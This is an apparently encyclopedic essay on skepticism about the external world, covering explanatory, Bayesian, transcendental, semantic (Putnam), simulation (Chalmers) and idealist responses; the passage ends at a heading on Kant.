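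A follower of Hume can answer that the people in the cube have seen their own hands cast shadows. They have never observed these birds, but they know what it is for something to cause a shadow, whereas nobody has observed anything outside experience causing an experience. The example therefore shows that people can infer a particular cause they haven't observed, but not that they can infer a kind of cause they have never experienced. If the inference from experience to objects is good, something other than observed connections must make it good.

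### What connects the evidence with the conclusion

Richard Fumerton makes this a general requirement in his principle of inferential justification, which the palm reader violates. If he is right, the woman in the kitchen cannot justifiably infer that there is a cup unless she is justified in believing that her experiences make its presence probable.

In *The Principle of Inferential Justification, Scepticism, and Causal Beliefs*, Corbi (2000) follows Christopher Hookway in doubting that the principle applies to whole classes of belief at once. Suppose an engineer concludes that a bridge collapsed because a bolt snapped. She can ask whether the bolt is good evidence, but only against the background of what she already accepts about bridges. Corbi argues that if a cause is always a cause against some background, it makes no sense to ask, without any background, what connects experience with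 objects. His conclusion is conditional on a disputed theory of causation. Even if he is right, this does not help anyone who argues from the order of experience, because such a person sets the background aside at the start.

Michael Huemer once rejected the principle. In *Fumerton's Principle of Inferential Justification*, he argued that a person's evidence only has to make her conclusion probable, whether or not she is justified in believing that it does. The inference to cups could then be good even if nobody could say why. But Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, counts himself among the principle's defenders, so he has to explain how people could be justified in believing that experience makes an external world probable. He answers that some judgments of probability do not depend on experience, and that these are enough to count against a deceiver.

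### A computer that copies the world

Russell's cat is weak evidence against a thorough deception. Suppose a computer causes all the woman's experiences and keeps a file on each thing she seems to see. The cat's file would persist while she looked away, and the program could change the cat's position and increase its hunger minute by minute. Vogel (1993) asks what could make the commonsense explanation of our experience more acceptable than a skeptical one. He had proposed an answer in 1990, which Carter quotes at length in *Abduction, Skepticism, and Indirect Realism*.

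In Vogel's example, someone seems to see a hyacinth beside her door. On the ordinary view, a hyacinth is there. On the computer hypothesis, a piece of a disk stores information about a hyacinth, and a physical feature of that piece, which Vogel calls its "pseudo location", makes the hyacinth seem to be beside the door. Vogel points out that two objects are never in the same place at the same time. He thinks this needs no law if the objects are real, because it is part of the nature of physical objects. But two files could easily contain the same coordinates, so the computer must follow an extra rule that prevents it. The computer hypothesis is therefore less simple than the ordinary one.

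Carter denies that objects necessarily exclude one another. Electrons do, but the exclusion principle does not apply to particles such as photons. Physicists learned this by experiment, and someone arguing from experience alone cannot assume their results. Vogel could instead start from the appearance that things never overlap. Carter replies that nobody could have the idea of overlapping objects without some acquaintance with objects. This reply is weaker, since having an idea of objects is different from assuming that there are any. But even if Vogel is right, the ordinary view needs only one fewer rule than its rival, and it isn't clear how much less probable one extra rule makes a hypothesis.

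Laurence BonJour made a similar but broader comparison. On the ordinary hypothesis, a cup looks round from above and oval from the side because it is round. A demon who wanted to produce the same looks would need a model of the cup, to work out how it would look from each position, and a way to turn that model into experiences. But the ordinary hypothesis needs light, eyes and a brain as well as a cup, so it does not obviously have fewer parts.

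Ernest Sosa raises a more general worry, which Carter endorses. The order in someone's experience is mostly order over time, and very little of it shows in what she is experiencing now and can directly recall. If she adds what other people have told her, she assumes part of the world she set out to infer. Sosa also says that if people could make the inference but do not, their ordinary beliefs are like a theorem accepted as a guess before anyone has proved it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, BonJour thinks ordinary people can see well enough that their view is the better explanation. He may be right, but anyone who makes the argument still has to trust her memory, so she does not start from experience alone.

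### A deceiver who could do anything

Huemer has a stronger argument, and he credits BonJour with an early version. The hypothesis that one is a brain in a vat, whose experiences come from scientists with a computer, predicts almost nothing unless it specifies which experiences the scientists cause. Huemer had a computer make 200 images by giving each dot in a grid of a thousand by a thousand a random colour. They all looked like the static on an old television. If every possible course of experience were equally likely, the brain would almost certainly experience something like this static.

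The skeptic can reply that the scientists have purposes and do not choose at random. Huemer answers that they might want to give the brain pleasure, make it laugh, or show it nothing but purple, but few would want to simulate a bland, ordinary life in the early twenty-first century. Those who did would need a flawless machine and an enormous program without noticeable bugs. He compares the skeptic to someone who hears Newton's explanation of the planets' orbits and suggests that God pushes the planets along those paths, though God could have pushed them along any others or changed their paths on any date.

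A world of real objects could also be chaotic, and then even accurate perception would be incoherent. Huemer grants this, so he builds into realism the claim that the world contains lasting objects that obey laws. He thinks the skeptic cannot object, because the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis also assumes such objects, namely the vat and the computer. This is a fair reply to that hypothesis, but less fair to a skeptic who proposes a bodiless demon or a mind that dreams everything, since neither requires physical objects. Compared with these hypotheses, realism makes an extra assumption about laws of nature, which should lower its prior probability.

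### The argument in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that a world of real objects gives the orderly course of the woman's experience, E, a probability of 0.1, and that an unspecified deceiver, who could produce anything, gives it 0.001. Bayes's rule can be written as a comparison of two hypotheses:

P(real | E) / P(deceiver | E) = P(real) / P(deceiver) × P(E | real) / P(E | deceiver)

If the woman first thought the two equally likely, the odds become 1 × 0.1 / 0.001, or 100 to 1 in favour of real objects.

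The skeptic can then stipulate that the deceiver copies the real world. This deceiver also gives her experience a probability of 0.1, so the experience does not count against it. But the hypothesis is more specific, which lowers its prior probability. If only one deceiver in a hundred would copy the real world, the copying deceiver has a hundredth of the prior probability of the unspecified deceiver. The odds in favor of the real world are 100 × 0.1 / 0.1, which is 100 to 1 again. Huemer compares the skeptic's move to pushing a bump around under a rug, since the improbability has only moved from the experience to the prior.

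The unspecified deceiver might be a copying one, so the copying deceiver is not an additional rival. With these figures, copying deceivers account for all of the 0.001, since 0.01 × 0.1 is 0.001 and the other deceivers never produce experience like hers. The second calculation also shows that her experience does not count against a copying deceiver. The odds were already 100 to 1 before she opened her eyes, so the result depends entirely on the priors, as it did for the woman at the curtain.

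| Prior odds, real objects to deceivers | Deceivers who copy the real world | Odds after the experience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 to 1 |
| 1 to 1 | 1 in 2 | 2 to 1 |
| 1 to 20 | 1 in 100 | 5 to 1 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 to 10 |

The second row would suit someone who thinks a being able to deceive her so thoroughly would probably want to do it well. The third would suit someone who can think of twenty kinds of deception and initially considers each as likely as real objects.

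### How to spread the priors

Huemer starts with roughly equal priors because he thinks neither hypothesis is much simpler or more specific than the other. To estimate how a deceiver would behave, he uses the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. But people can divide up the possibilities in different ways and get different probabilities. Suppose someone took between one and two hours to travel 100 miles. If all times in that range are equally likely, the chance that the journey took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. However, the traveller's speed was between 50 and 100 miles an hour, and if all speeds in that range are equally likely, the chance is 2/3.

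Huemer thinks 2/3 is correct because the speed explains the time, not the other way round. For the brain in the vat, he considers two ways of dividing the possibilities, by courses of experience and by the scientists' purposes and skills. He says both strongly favour the ordinary view, and that a skeptic who prefers another division must say what it is. He gives no figure for the scientists because he says one would be very difficult to estimate.

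Bradley asks what happens if simpler hypotheses get higher priors. He compares hypotheses that all predict a person's exact experience, so only the priors matter. In the simplest, nobody ever builds a realistic simulation. In the next, someone does. In the one after that, the inhabitants of the simulation build another, and so on without end. The series has a simplest hypothesis but no most complex one, and the probabilities must add up to 1, so they have to fall as the layers increase.

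This makes the hypothesis without simulations the most probable one, but it might not be very probable. If each hypothesis is seven tenths as probable as the one before, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.21, 0.147 and so on, and the chance of at least one simulation is 0.7. If each is a hundredth as probable as the one before, the hypothesis without simulations has a probability of 0.99. A preference for simplicity does not determine which series is right. Universal induction sets a rate by halving a hypothesis's weight for every extra binary digit in its shortest description, but the length of that description depends on the language used to write it.

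Bradley concludes that the gains for the ordinary view are modest and that skepticism remains a serious alternative. Huemer could answer that a realistic simulation requires makers with such unusual purposes and skills that each added layer should be much less probable. This seems right for simulations, since we know something about how hard programming is. But we learned that from experience of the world, so someone who has not yet inferred an external world cannot rely on it.

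### Why prefer simple hypotheses?

People sometimes defend simplicity by pointing out that simple theories have often turned out well, but this gives us reason to expect the same in future only if we already prefer the simple hypothesis that the future will be like the past. Carter discusses the same problem for inference to the best explanation, which people seem unable to defend without using it. He quotes David Enoch and Joshua Schechter's remark that nobody would be justified in using "Inference to the Third Worst Explanation". Something must distinguish the good rule from the bad one, but it is hard to say what without appealing to how well it would explain things. Carter does not think this refutes the explanatory argument, because every basic rule of inference has the same problem.

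Several philosophers conclude that the support must come from reason alone. In *The abductivist reply to skepticism* (2009), James Beebe argues that most explanatory replies to the skeptic fail, and that only versions supported by reason alone can avoid the obvious objections. Huemer, in *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning*, argues that every inference from observation relies on background probabilities that neither observation nor logic can justify. We do not perceive probabilities, so if any judgments of probability are justified, and the reasons for them neither run in a circle nor go on forever, some must be justified without observation or inference.

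Huemer points out that a skeptic who denies that any judgments of probability are justified has no grounds for saying that an external world is improbable or that our belief in it is poorly supported. This is a good reply to a skeptic who wants to reach that conclusion, but it leaves the believer with no grounds for her confidence either. Fumerton, in *Reasoning to the Best Explanation*, doubts that explanatory reasoning is a fundamental source of rational belief. If he is right, such reasoning cannot end the regress of reasons.

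A preference for simple hypotheses assumes less than the premise that the senses are reliable, because it is not about the senses or an external world. A detective can use it to choose between suspects. Someone who believed only in her own mind could share it, and might claim that it supports her, because she believes in fewer things than anyone else. So it supports belief in an external world only if a simple hypothesis is something like one that needs few separate rules, rather than one that includes few things. Like the reliability premise, it has to be in place before experience can support belief in an external world, and experience cannot establish it.

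Russell eventually accepted something closer to a premise about the world. In *Human Knowledge* (1948), he held that scientific inference needs five postulates. The first is that things tend to persist, so that near any event there is usually a very similar one a moment later. Put roughly, the second is that people can often trace a chain of events and infer some of its members from others, and the third is that causes act across a distance only through intermediate links. The fourth is that when many similar patterns occur around a centre, they usually come from an event there with the same structure. The fifth is that when one kind of event seems to cause another wherever people can observe both, it probably does so where they can observe only one.

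In the cat example, these postulates replace Russell's 1912 appeal to simplicity. The first and third support the inference that the cat walked across the room between sightings, and the last that it gets hungry, because Russell has felt hungry himself and behaved in similar ways. The fourth would explain why ten diners see similar tablecloths. Russell said that experience confirms the consequences of the postulates that people can check, but cannot establish the postulates themselves. He thought that either we know something independently of experience or science is "moonshine". He attributed our readiness to reason in accordance with the postulates to adaptation, since animals survive by forming expectations that mostly come true. This explains why people make such inferences, but, like other appeals to evolution, it relies on what biologists have observed.

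Anyone who accepts Russell's postulates has already accepted that events she does not observe are connected with those she does. So for the later Russell, belief in an orderly external world rests on the kind of premise that the explanatory argument was supposed to replace. He stated the postulates cautiously, with words like "usually" and "often", and they do not imply that any particular perception is accurate.

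### Matter or an orderly mind

Even with these assumptions, the cat is poor evidence for matter. Its hunger suggests another mind in the room, which idealists can accept. Its walk from one corner to another suggests that something continued while Russell was not looking, but that something could be a series of experiences in some other mind, or the activity of a mind that causes Russell's experiences.

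The hypothesis of an orderly mind also does well in the calculation. If our experiences are caused by a mind that by its nature acts in regular ways, their order might have a probability of 0.1, just as it does if real objects cause them. Huemer would object that a mind could do anything, so specifying an orderly one lowers the prior. But matter could do anything too, which is why he added laws to it. It is unclear why specifying regularity should lower the prior more for a mind than for matter. The deceiver hypothesis had its prior lowered further because the deceiver had to imitate a material world that did not exist, but the idealist's mind is not imitating anything.

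Hasan (2018) argues in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects* that spatial objects explain the spatial content of visual experience better than the traditional skeptical hypotheses do. This is a good reason to believe in spatial objects rather than a deceiving demon. It is a weaker reason to prefer matter to a mental reality with the same spatial order, since both would explain why a cup looks round from above and oval from the side. Huemer says that a theory that predicted experiences like ours, and could not easily have predicted others, would be a new theory about the nature of reality, as Copernicus's was, rather than a skeptical hypothesis.

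The order of experience does not clearly favor idealism either. Hume's list of unknown causes included an invisible spirit, and nobody has observed a spirit or matter causing an experience. Idealists can say that we at least know there are minds, so their theory needs only one kind of thing. They can also cite Hume's view that matter without any of the qualities we perceive is an "unknown, inexplicable something". Materialists can say that physics already describes a system of laws that accounts for experience in great detail, and that calling this system mental explains nothing further. Which theory is simpler depends on whether one counts kinds of things or additions to physics, and the order of experience does not settle which to count.

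## Arguments that thought already requires an external world

Russell and Huemer begin with a person who knows her own experiences, and look for a good inference from those experiences to something beyond them. Some philosophers think that having ordered experiences, or being able to ask whether they are deceptive, already requires an external world. If so, the existence premise need not be assumed or defended as the best explanation, because it follows from something the skeptic grants.

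Philosophers call these transcendental arguments. The premises of each are a fact about the mind that the skeptic accepts and the claim that this fact would be impossible unless something she doubts were also true. That claim cannot rest on a law of nature. People learned by observation that nobody can see without light, for example, and the skeptic doubts observation.

### Kant's argument from time

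The usual model for these arguments is Kant's *Refutation of Idealism*, which he added to the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* in 1787. Kant thought it a scandal that philosophers had to accept things outside us "merely on faith". His main target was Descartes, who was certain that he existed but had to infer everything else. Kant agreed that this inference is unreliable, since an experience may be caused by the person who has it, but he denied that people have to make it. His proof is very short, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* expands it, drawing on Hume, roughly as follows.

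1. I am aware of my experiences as coming in a certain order.
2. To be aware of this order, I must be aware of something that lasts while my experiences change.
3. The lasting thing cannot be one of my experiences, because they come and go.
4. It cannot be my self either, because when I look inward I find only experiences and no self that lasts through them.
5. So I perceive something lasting outside me, in space.

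Paul Guyer and Georges Dicker argue that knowing the order of one's experiences takes more than memory. Suppose a woman remembers swimming in the sea and remembers walking home. Neither memory has a date on it, so she can't tell from the two memories alone which came first. But if she remembers that her hair was wet on the walk, or that the sun was lower, she can work out the order by treating her experiences as effects of things that changed in a regular way. Kant mentions the movement of the sun as a way of telling the time.

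In *Causal Refutations of Idealism*, Chignell (2010) tests this version step by step. Someone who doubts memory will reject its starting point, that she knows the order of her experiences, because she thinks her memories may be false or in the wrong order. Descartes seems to doubt his memory at some points and rely on it at others, so it is unclear whether even Kant's chosen opponent would accept the starting point.

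The claim that this knowledge requires something lasting also has exceptions. A person watching the second half of a match may think about the first half, and if she later remembers doing so, she can tell from that memory alone which half came first. Few memories are like this, but someone who heard a voice in her head counting every second from her birth, or a tone rising slowly throughout her life, could date all her experiences by it. Guyer and Dicker accept this and reply that people do not have such inner clocks.

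Chignell thinks this reply ruins the argument as a reading of Kant, who wanted a proof from necessary truths. The reply seems less damaging to the argument itself, since a skeptic can tell by introspection that no voice is counting. However, the example suggests that the regular thing a person needs does not have to be outside her.

The claim that the lasting thing cannot be in her is weak for the same reason. Kant sometimes writes as if people are aware of a lasting self, though not of what that self is in itself. One part of a mind can also cause changes in another, as when thinking of a friend brings back memories of a holiday in Scotland. Descartes wondered whether a hidden faculty of his own might be producing all his experiences.

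A brain in a vat shows what is wrong with the last step. Suppose a computer makes the brain seem to see a hall clock, and the computer keeps good time. The brain can order its experiences correctly by consulting the clock. This works because the computer is something lasting outside the brain, but the brain has never perceived the computer. So even if knowing the order of one's experiences requires something outside oneself, it does not seem to require perceiving that thing.

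If Kant's proof worked, it would establish the existence premise and also that people perceive some outer things. But he says that not every experience of an outer thing is accurate, because some are dreams or delusions. He thought that dreams only reproduce what people have perceived before, and that people have to find out which experiences are real by checking how well they fit with the rest. Bader, in *The role of Kant's Refutation of Idealism*, agrees that the proof is meant to show only that some outer objects are real, not which ones. A person could order her experiences with a few good clocks and still be wrong about most of what she saw.

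Guyer and Dicker's version would establish even less about the present, because it concerns the order of *past* experiences. Chignell points out that a demon might have started deceiving someone in the middle of her life. Her memories of real suns and clocks would still let her date her childhood, but everything she now seemed to see would be false.

Kim (2024) suggests that Kant was explaining why Descartes's position is attractive and then using his own theory of space and time to locate the mistake behind it, rather than trying to prove to a skeptic that the world exists. This reading helps explain why the argument is so brief, but it also means that the argument gives people who reject Kant's theory no reason to change their minds.

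### Stroud's objection

In the 1960s P. F. Strawson tried to keep the core of Kant's argument without Kant's theory of the mind. He argued that nobody can think of her experiences as *hers* unless she can distinguish how things are from how she experiences them. She can draw this distinction only if she experiences objects that do not depend on her. Strawson concluded that such objects exist.

Barry Stroud replied in 1968 that a skeptic can accept almost all of this. Even if a person cannot think of herself as having experiences unless she *believes* that there are independent objects, or unless it looks to her as if there are, it doesn't follow that there are any. The same reply works against Kant, because the brain in the vat can order its experiences by a clock that it only believes is in the hall.

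Stroud thought that either verificationism or idealism could close the gap between what people must believe and what is true. Verificationism holds that a statement is meaningful only if it can be verified, and idealism holds that there is no gap between how the world is and how it appears. But either doctrine would answer the skeptic without Kant's or Strawson's arguments. Stroud later added that establishing a necessary connection between facts about minds and facts about everything else would be "a truly remarkable feat".

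Stroud accepts necessary connections between one way of thinking and another, and his critics complain that he never explains why these are easier to establish than connections between thought and the world. But both kinds may be open to doubt. Robert Stern points out that a skeptic who distrusts perception has little reason to trust the faculty by which philosophers detect necessary connections.

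Schüz (2023), in *Rehabilitating Transcendental Arguments*, argues that Stroud has not shown that his objection works against every possible argument of this kind. The fact that a belief may be false is not enough to show this, because an argument might rely on something other than people holding a belief. For example, "someone is thinking" must be true if anybody doubts it, and a skeptic would gain nothing by replacing it with "someone believes that someone is thinking". So some truths do follow from the existence of thought, but this one is about minds and does not help prove that anything else exists.

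Schüz thinks that a few beliefs about the world are also safe from Stroud's objection because they make up people's standard of what is objective, much as a metal bar in Paris once set the length of a metre, so that it made no sense to ask whether the bar was really a metre long. He does not offer this as a refutation of skepticism about the external world, and a skeptic could reply that it doesn't answer her question, since people can have a standard for telling real cups from imaginary ones even if every cup they have ever seen was simulated.

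### More modest conclusions

Stern, in *Transcendental Arguments*, and others accept that these arguments show only how things must appear to us or what we must believe, but they disagree about how useful that conclusion is.

One suggestion is that these arguments show a kind of incoherence in the skeptic's position. Strawson wrote that she "pretends to accept a conceptual scheme" of lasting objects in space and time, but quietly rejects one of the conditions for using it. If she can state her doubt only by relying on what she doubts, her doubt makes no sense. But she can reply that if the beliefs of people who use the scheme lead to such doubts, those people have to resolve the doubts. Strawson later stopped trying to refute the skeptic, but he thought the arguments could still show which beliefs are so basic that no doubt could shift them.

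Stroud's own suggestion uses a puzzle that Moore noticed. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. Suppose that nobody can think without believing that there are lasting objects. Then nobody could consistently conclude that this belief is false, because she would have to hold it to reach that conclusion. She could not discover that other people were wrong about it either. Stroud calls such a belief invulnerable but insists that it might still be untrue.

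Stern wants to use modest arguments against a skeptic who doesn't demand certainty and complains only that our beliefs are badly supported by our own standards. Such a skeptic might say that belief in other minds rests on a poor inference from a single case, one's own. Stern replies that if people could not think of themselves as having minds unless others already appeared to them as persons, the belief would rest on how others appear and not on that inference. A similar reply could be made about objects such as cups. If nobody can have experience without seeming to perceive lasting things, then no one has ever been in the position Russell cautiously starts from, with patches of colour and no cats.

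That reply explains why people do not have to build the world up from patches of colour. It supports belief in cups only if the appearance of a cup is a reason to believe in one, which is the dogmatist's claim. Someone who rejects that claim will not accept it merely because the appearance is unavoidable.

### Examining everything at once

Stroud also claimed, independently of any particular argument, that skepticism is "conditionally correct", meaning that it is the only possible result if we examine all our knowledge of the world together. In such an examination, we can't use any of that knowledge to explain how we have the rest. The senses alone give us only what a dreamer could also have, so we need a principle that connects experience with the world. A principle strong enough to do this already contains the kind of knowledge we were trying to explain, and a weaker one can't take us beyond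 experience.

Hasanoglu (2016), in *Against the conditional correctness of scepticism*, thinks this confuses two rules. An auditor should not assume that a company's figures are right, but she need not assume that they are wrong. Similarly, a person who examines all her knowledge should not assume that she knows anything about the world, but she need not assume that she knows nothing about it. If she does assume that she knows nothing about it, she has to treat her experience as something that a dreamer could share, and skepticism seems unavoidable. If she only avoids assuming that she knows something, it remains an open question what experience is.

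She might find, for instance, that waking experience partly consists of skilled bodily dealings with the things around her. Dreams include no such dealings, so nobody could have this kind of experience while dreaming. This would be a discovery about the nature of experience, not a premise about cups, so Hasanoglu thinks she could use it without breaking the rules. He does not claim that the theory is true, only that skepticism is not inevitable if the theory might turn out to be the best one.

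The distinction between the rules is good, and Stroud needs more than the demand for generality to get his result. Whether the milder rule helps is much less clear. Evidence that experience involves skilled movement comes largely from watching how people and animals move. Even if the theory is true of waking experience, it has the same problem as disjunctivism. Hasanoglu says he knows he is having waking experience now, but a dreamer would say so too.

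### Putnam's brains in a vat

Hilary Putnam's argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) is about what words mean. He imagines that we are, and always have been, brains in a vat, and that automatic machinery that came into existence by chance produces all our experiences. He argues that if this were so, we could not say or think that it was.

Putnam relies on the idea that a word refers to something only if the two have a suitable causal connection. An ant crawling over a beach might happen to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* notes, few people would say that the ant had represented him. Putnam also imagined a planet just like ours, except that the clear liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. A man there could be in the same internal states as his twin on Earth, but when he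 says "water" he refers to his planet's liquid, not ours.

A lifelong brain in a vat has never had any contact with vats. If its word "vat" refers to anything, it must be to something that regularly prompts its use of the word, such as a feature of the computer program or a vat "in the image". If a speaker is not a brain in a vat, her sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false. If she is one, the sentence means that she is a brain in a vat in the image, which is also false, because in her experience she has a body and lives in a house. The sentence is therefore false whenever anyone says it, like "I do not exist".

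To conclude that she is *not* a brain in a vat, she also needs the premise that her sentence "I am not a brain in a vat" is true only if she is not a brain in a vat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* describes a serious difficulty with this seemingly trivial step. If she doesn't know whether she speaks English or the language of brains in vats, she doesn't know what her sentence means, and so she doesn't know which fact makes it true. Some philosophers reply that she can take this step in her own language without knowing which language it is, just as someone can use a language without knowing its name. But then, if she seriously supposes that she may be in a vat, she should also say that her word "vat" would refer to vats even there, which Putnam's argument needs her to deny. In *Brains in a Vat*, Kirk Ludwig argues that Putnam's assumptions together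 imply that we cannot know what we mean or think.

Putnam said that his method was neither purely empirical nor purely a priori, and that the skeptic who talks about computers, brains and nutrients takes all of these from our ordinary picture of the world. On this reading, Putnam starts by trusting that picture and shows that it does not undermine itself, because someone who accepts it, including what it implies about meaning, cannot conclude that she is a brain in a vat.

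The argument also works only against a deception that has lasted a whole life. If someone removed the woman's brain last night and connected it to a computer, her word "cup" would still mean what it meant yesterday, because she learned it from real cups. She would be wrong if she said "There is a cup on the table" and right if she said "I am a brain in a vat". Her words might in time come to refer to features of the program, but no one thinks this would happen overnight. The skeptic can therefore avoid the argument by supposing that the deception began recently. The skeptic can also suppose that English speakers built the machine and modelled its images on their own cups, which would connect the brain's words indirectly with real cups.

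Donald Davidson used a related idea to argue that other people exist. He held that a thought is about something definite only if another creature responds to the same thing and the two can compare their responses, much as surveyors fix a point by sighting it from two places. A lone mind would then have no thoughts. If this is right, each thinker can infer that there is an external world containing at least one other mind. The usual objection, from Stroud, is that a robot that responded in the right way would seem to serve just as well as another mind.

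### Tables made of computation

If the word "cup", as used by a lifelong brain in a vat, refers to whatever regularly prompts its use, then the brain is usually right when it says that there is a cup on the table. Putnam did not emphasise this consequence of his theory. David Chalmers develops a similar idea in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003) and *Reality+* (2022), though he relies less on a causal theory of words and more on a view about physics.

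Chalmers thinks that if we have spent our whole lives in a perfect computer simulation, then beings outside our space and time created the physical world, physical processes consist at bottom of computation, and our minds interact with the physical world from outside it. All of these would be surprising, but none implies that there are no tables. When physicists discovered that tables are made of atoms, which are mostly empty space, nobody concluded that people had been wrong to believe in tables. If physicists discovered that atoms are made of bits, Chalmers thinks we should conclude that tables are made of bits.

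His reason is that physics describes what particles do and how they are related, not what they are in themselves, so anything that does everything an electron does is an electron. Newman's objection showed that such a description would be nearly empty if any relation counted, so Chalmers requires the computer's states to affect one another in the same pattern as the states that physics describes. A file that only listed every particle's position would therefore not be a world.

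This makes Vogel's computer, with its file on the cat, less threatening. In a good enough simulation, what a person inside calls the cat's body is the process that the computer runs, and she is right to say that it moves while she looks away. A deceived double with the same experiences would also have mostly true beliefs if the demon kept track of a whole world as carefully as the computer does.

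Chalmers does not say this about every deception. The table applies his view to several cases.

| The woman's situation | Her belief that there is a cup in front of her | Her other beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Lifelong simulation of the whole physical world | True | Mostly true |
| Lifelong simulation of her own town | True | False about distant places |
| Lifelong simulation without atoms | True | False about atoms |
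| Simulation that began last night | False | Mostly true about the past |
| Random experiences that happen to look orderly | False | Mostly false |

The random case is extremely improbable, like one of Huemer's grids of random dots forming a picture of the kitchen. The simulation that began last night is not improbable for that reason, and Chalmers's argument gives no other reason to reject it. He therefore does not establish the reliability premise. He shows that the perfect lifelong simulation, a famous threat to that premise, does not threaten it if he is right about what cups are.

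Many people feel that something would still be missing, perhaps space. Two cups that stand side by side in the simulation may depend on circuits at opposite ends of a building. Chalmers answers that "side by side" refers to whatever relation plays the role of nearness in our physics, such as determining which things can collide. Newman, who thought that people know directly what nearness is, could not accept this. If he is right, the cups only behave as if they were near each other, and people in the simulation are wrong about where things are.

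Another candidate is the company of other conscious people. The woman believes that her friend enjoys the tea, but a program could produce the friend's words and smiles without any enjoyment. Chalmers thinks that a simulated brain could be conscious, so in a detailed enough simulation the friend might be as real as she is. If he is wrong, or if the program simulates only the friend's behaviour, one of her most important beliefs is false even if the cups are real. This is more than a loss of detail, since most people would rather learn that their house is made of bits than that the people they live with aren't conscious.

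The makers of the simulation could also switch it off, so the cups' existence would depend on a machine. This seems a weaker objection, since people who believe that God keeps the world in existence do not usually conclude that there are no cups.

If Chalmers is right, people who believe in cups are committed to a rather thin kind of external world. Something beyond their experience must persist when they are not looking, affect their experience, and have parts that act on one another in the pattern that physics describes. That is more than the existence premise says, but this something need not be matter. It could be a computer or a mind, as long as either followed the same pattern.

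## What idealists begin from

Chalmers leaves open whether the thing that persists when nobody is looking is matter, a computer or a mind. Idealists say it is mental, and many of them deny that it lies behind experience. In their view, the cup on the table consists of experiences, and the woman in the kitchen has some of those experiences when she looks at it.

This suggests a quick answer to the skeptic, who traditionally argues that only appearances are directly before the mind and then asks how anyone could reason from appearances to cups. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Berkeley and Descartes agree about what is before the mind but disagree about what cups are. If a cup is a collection of appearances, as Berkeley holds, there seems to be no gap between the two.

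### Berkeley's argument

Berkeley starts from the claims that people perceive houses, mountains and cups, and that people perceive only ideas. It follows that houses, mountains and cups are ideas, or collections of them. Since ideas exist only in minds, a cup exists only as long as some mind perceives it.

Most realists think that "perceive" changes its meaning between the two claims. A person sees a cup *by* having an experience of it, and it doesn't follow that the experience is what she sees. Berkeley replied that she then perceives the cup only in a loose sense. Someone who looks at a picture of Julius Caesar strictly sees only coloured shapes, and thinks of Caesar because of other things she knows. But this comparison assumes that having an experience is like looking at a picture. Many realists now say that having the experience is seeing the cup, and that the experience doesn't come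 between her and the cup, just as her grip doesn't come between her hand and the handle.

Berkeley also argued that matter would be unknowable even if it existed. A mind could have exactly our series of ideas without any bodies to cause them, and it would have all the reasons we have to believe in bodies. Skeptics use this possibility to attack our knowledge of things like cups, but Berkeley used it to attack matter while maintaining that we know cups exist. However, a mind could also have the same series of ideas without any other people existing. Berkeley believed in other people because some of his ideas, such as those of voices and gestures, seemed to be the effects of minds like his own. A skeptic can question that inference just as Berkeley questioned the inference to matter.

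### What Berkeley needs God for

Helen Yetter-Chappell (2024), in *Reality is the tapestry of perception*, illustrates the obvious difficulty with a chocolate cake. If the cake consists of a brown look, a sweet taste and so on, it is unclear what happens to it overnight in a closed fridge, or whether it has a back when nobody is behind it. Berkeley gave two answers about the table in his study. When he was out of the room, he could still say that the table existed, meaning either that he would perceive it if he went in or that some other spirit was perceiving it.

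The second answer leads to God. Berkeley noticed that when he opened his eyes in daylight, he could not choose what he would see, and he concluded that something other than his own will caused those ideas. He thought that ideas themselves do nothing, and he had already rejected matter, so he reasoned that the cause had to be another mind. He inferred from the steady and intricate order of the ideas that this mind was very wise and powerful.

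God therefore keeps the cake in existence while the fridge is shut, and he makes experience regular, so that the brown look usually goes with the sweet taste and everyone at the table sees a cake. In *Idealism Vindicated*, Adams (2007) remembers wondering at fifteen why his friend Mike had perceptions so similar to his own if independent objects did not cause them. He answered that God gave them both similar perceptions so that they could communicate.

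Scholars disagree about how Berkeley's God keeps things in existence. In a well-known limerick, God is always watching the tree in the quad. But God presumably has ideas of all possible trees, including those that never grew, so his having an idea of a tree is not enough to make it real. Yetter-Chappell's *Idealism Without God* mentions Kenneth Winkler's suggestion that God must also intend people in the right place to experience the tree.

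Berkeley's theory closely resembles the skeptical hypothesis that a powerful mind produces all our sensory experiences directly and no matter corresponds to them. Descartes thought that a God who did this would be a deceiver, whereas Berkeley thought that this is how God makes real cups. They disagree about what people believe when they believe in cups. If Berkeley is right, our ordinary beliefs would still be true under a perfect lifelong deception about matter, much as Chalmers thinks they would be in a perfect lifelong simulation. But Berkeley still has to trust that God will go on causing ideas in the same order.

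### Possible experiences

Berkeley's first answer about the table does not depend on God. In 1865 John Stuart Mill described matter as a permanent possibility of sensation, and philosophers call views of this kind phenomenalism. On such views, to say that there is a cake in the closed fridge is to say what people would experience if they opened it. Michael Pelczar has recently defended a version of phenomenalism.

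Phenomenalism leaves the skeptic very little to say about objects as such. The skeptic cannot suggest that there is no cake even though all possible experiences are just as they would be if there were one, because on this view a cake is nothing more than those possibilities. But the possibilities go far beyond anything that one person experiences. Someone who glances at a cake still has to predict what she would taste, and the skeptic can ask why she should trust the prediction.

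The possibilities are also hard to describe without mentioning physical things. Opening the fridge would give someone an experience of a cake only if the light works, her eyes are normal and nobody has put a lid over the plate. A phenomenalist must turn each of these conditions into a claim about experiences, and those claims will have conditions of their own. Roderick Chisholm pressed this objection in 1948, and it greatly weakened the case for phenomenalism.

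Phenomenalism also has trouble explaining the possibilities of experience. Yetter-Chappell, in *Idealism and the Best of All (Subjectively Indistinguishable) Possible Worlds*, notes that a phenomenalist who gives up God has to accept them as basic facts. If three people would all see a cake on opening the fridge, a realist can explain this by saying that there is a cake in it. A phenomenalist cannot, because for him "there is a cake in it" only means that they would see one. Every theory leaves something unexplained, but phenomenalism reaches that point very early.

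### Kant's division

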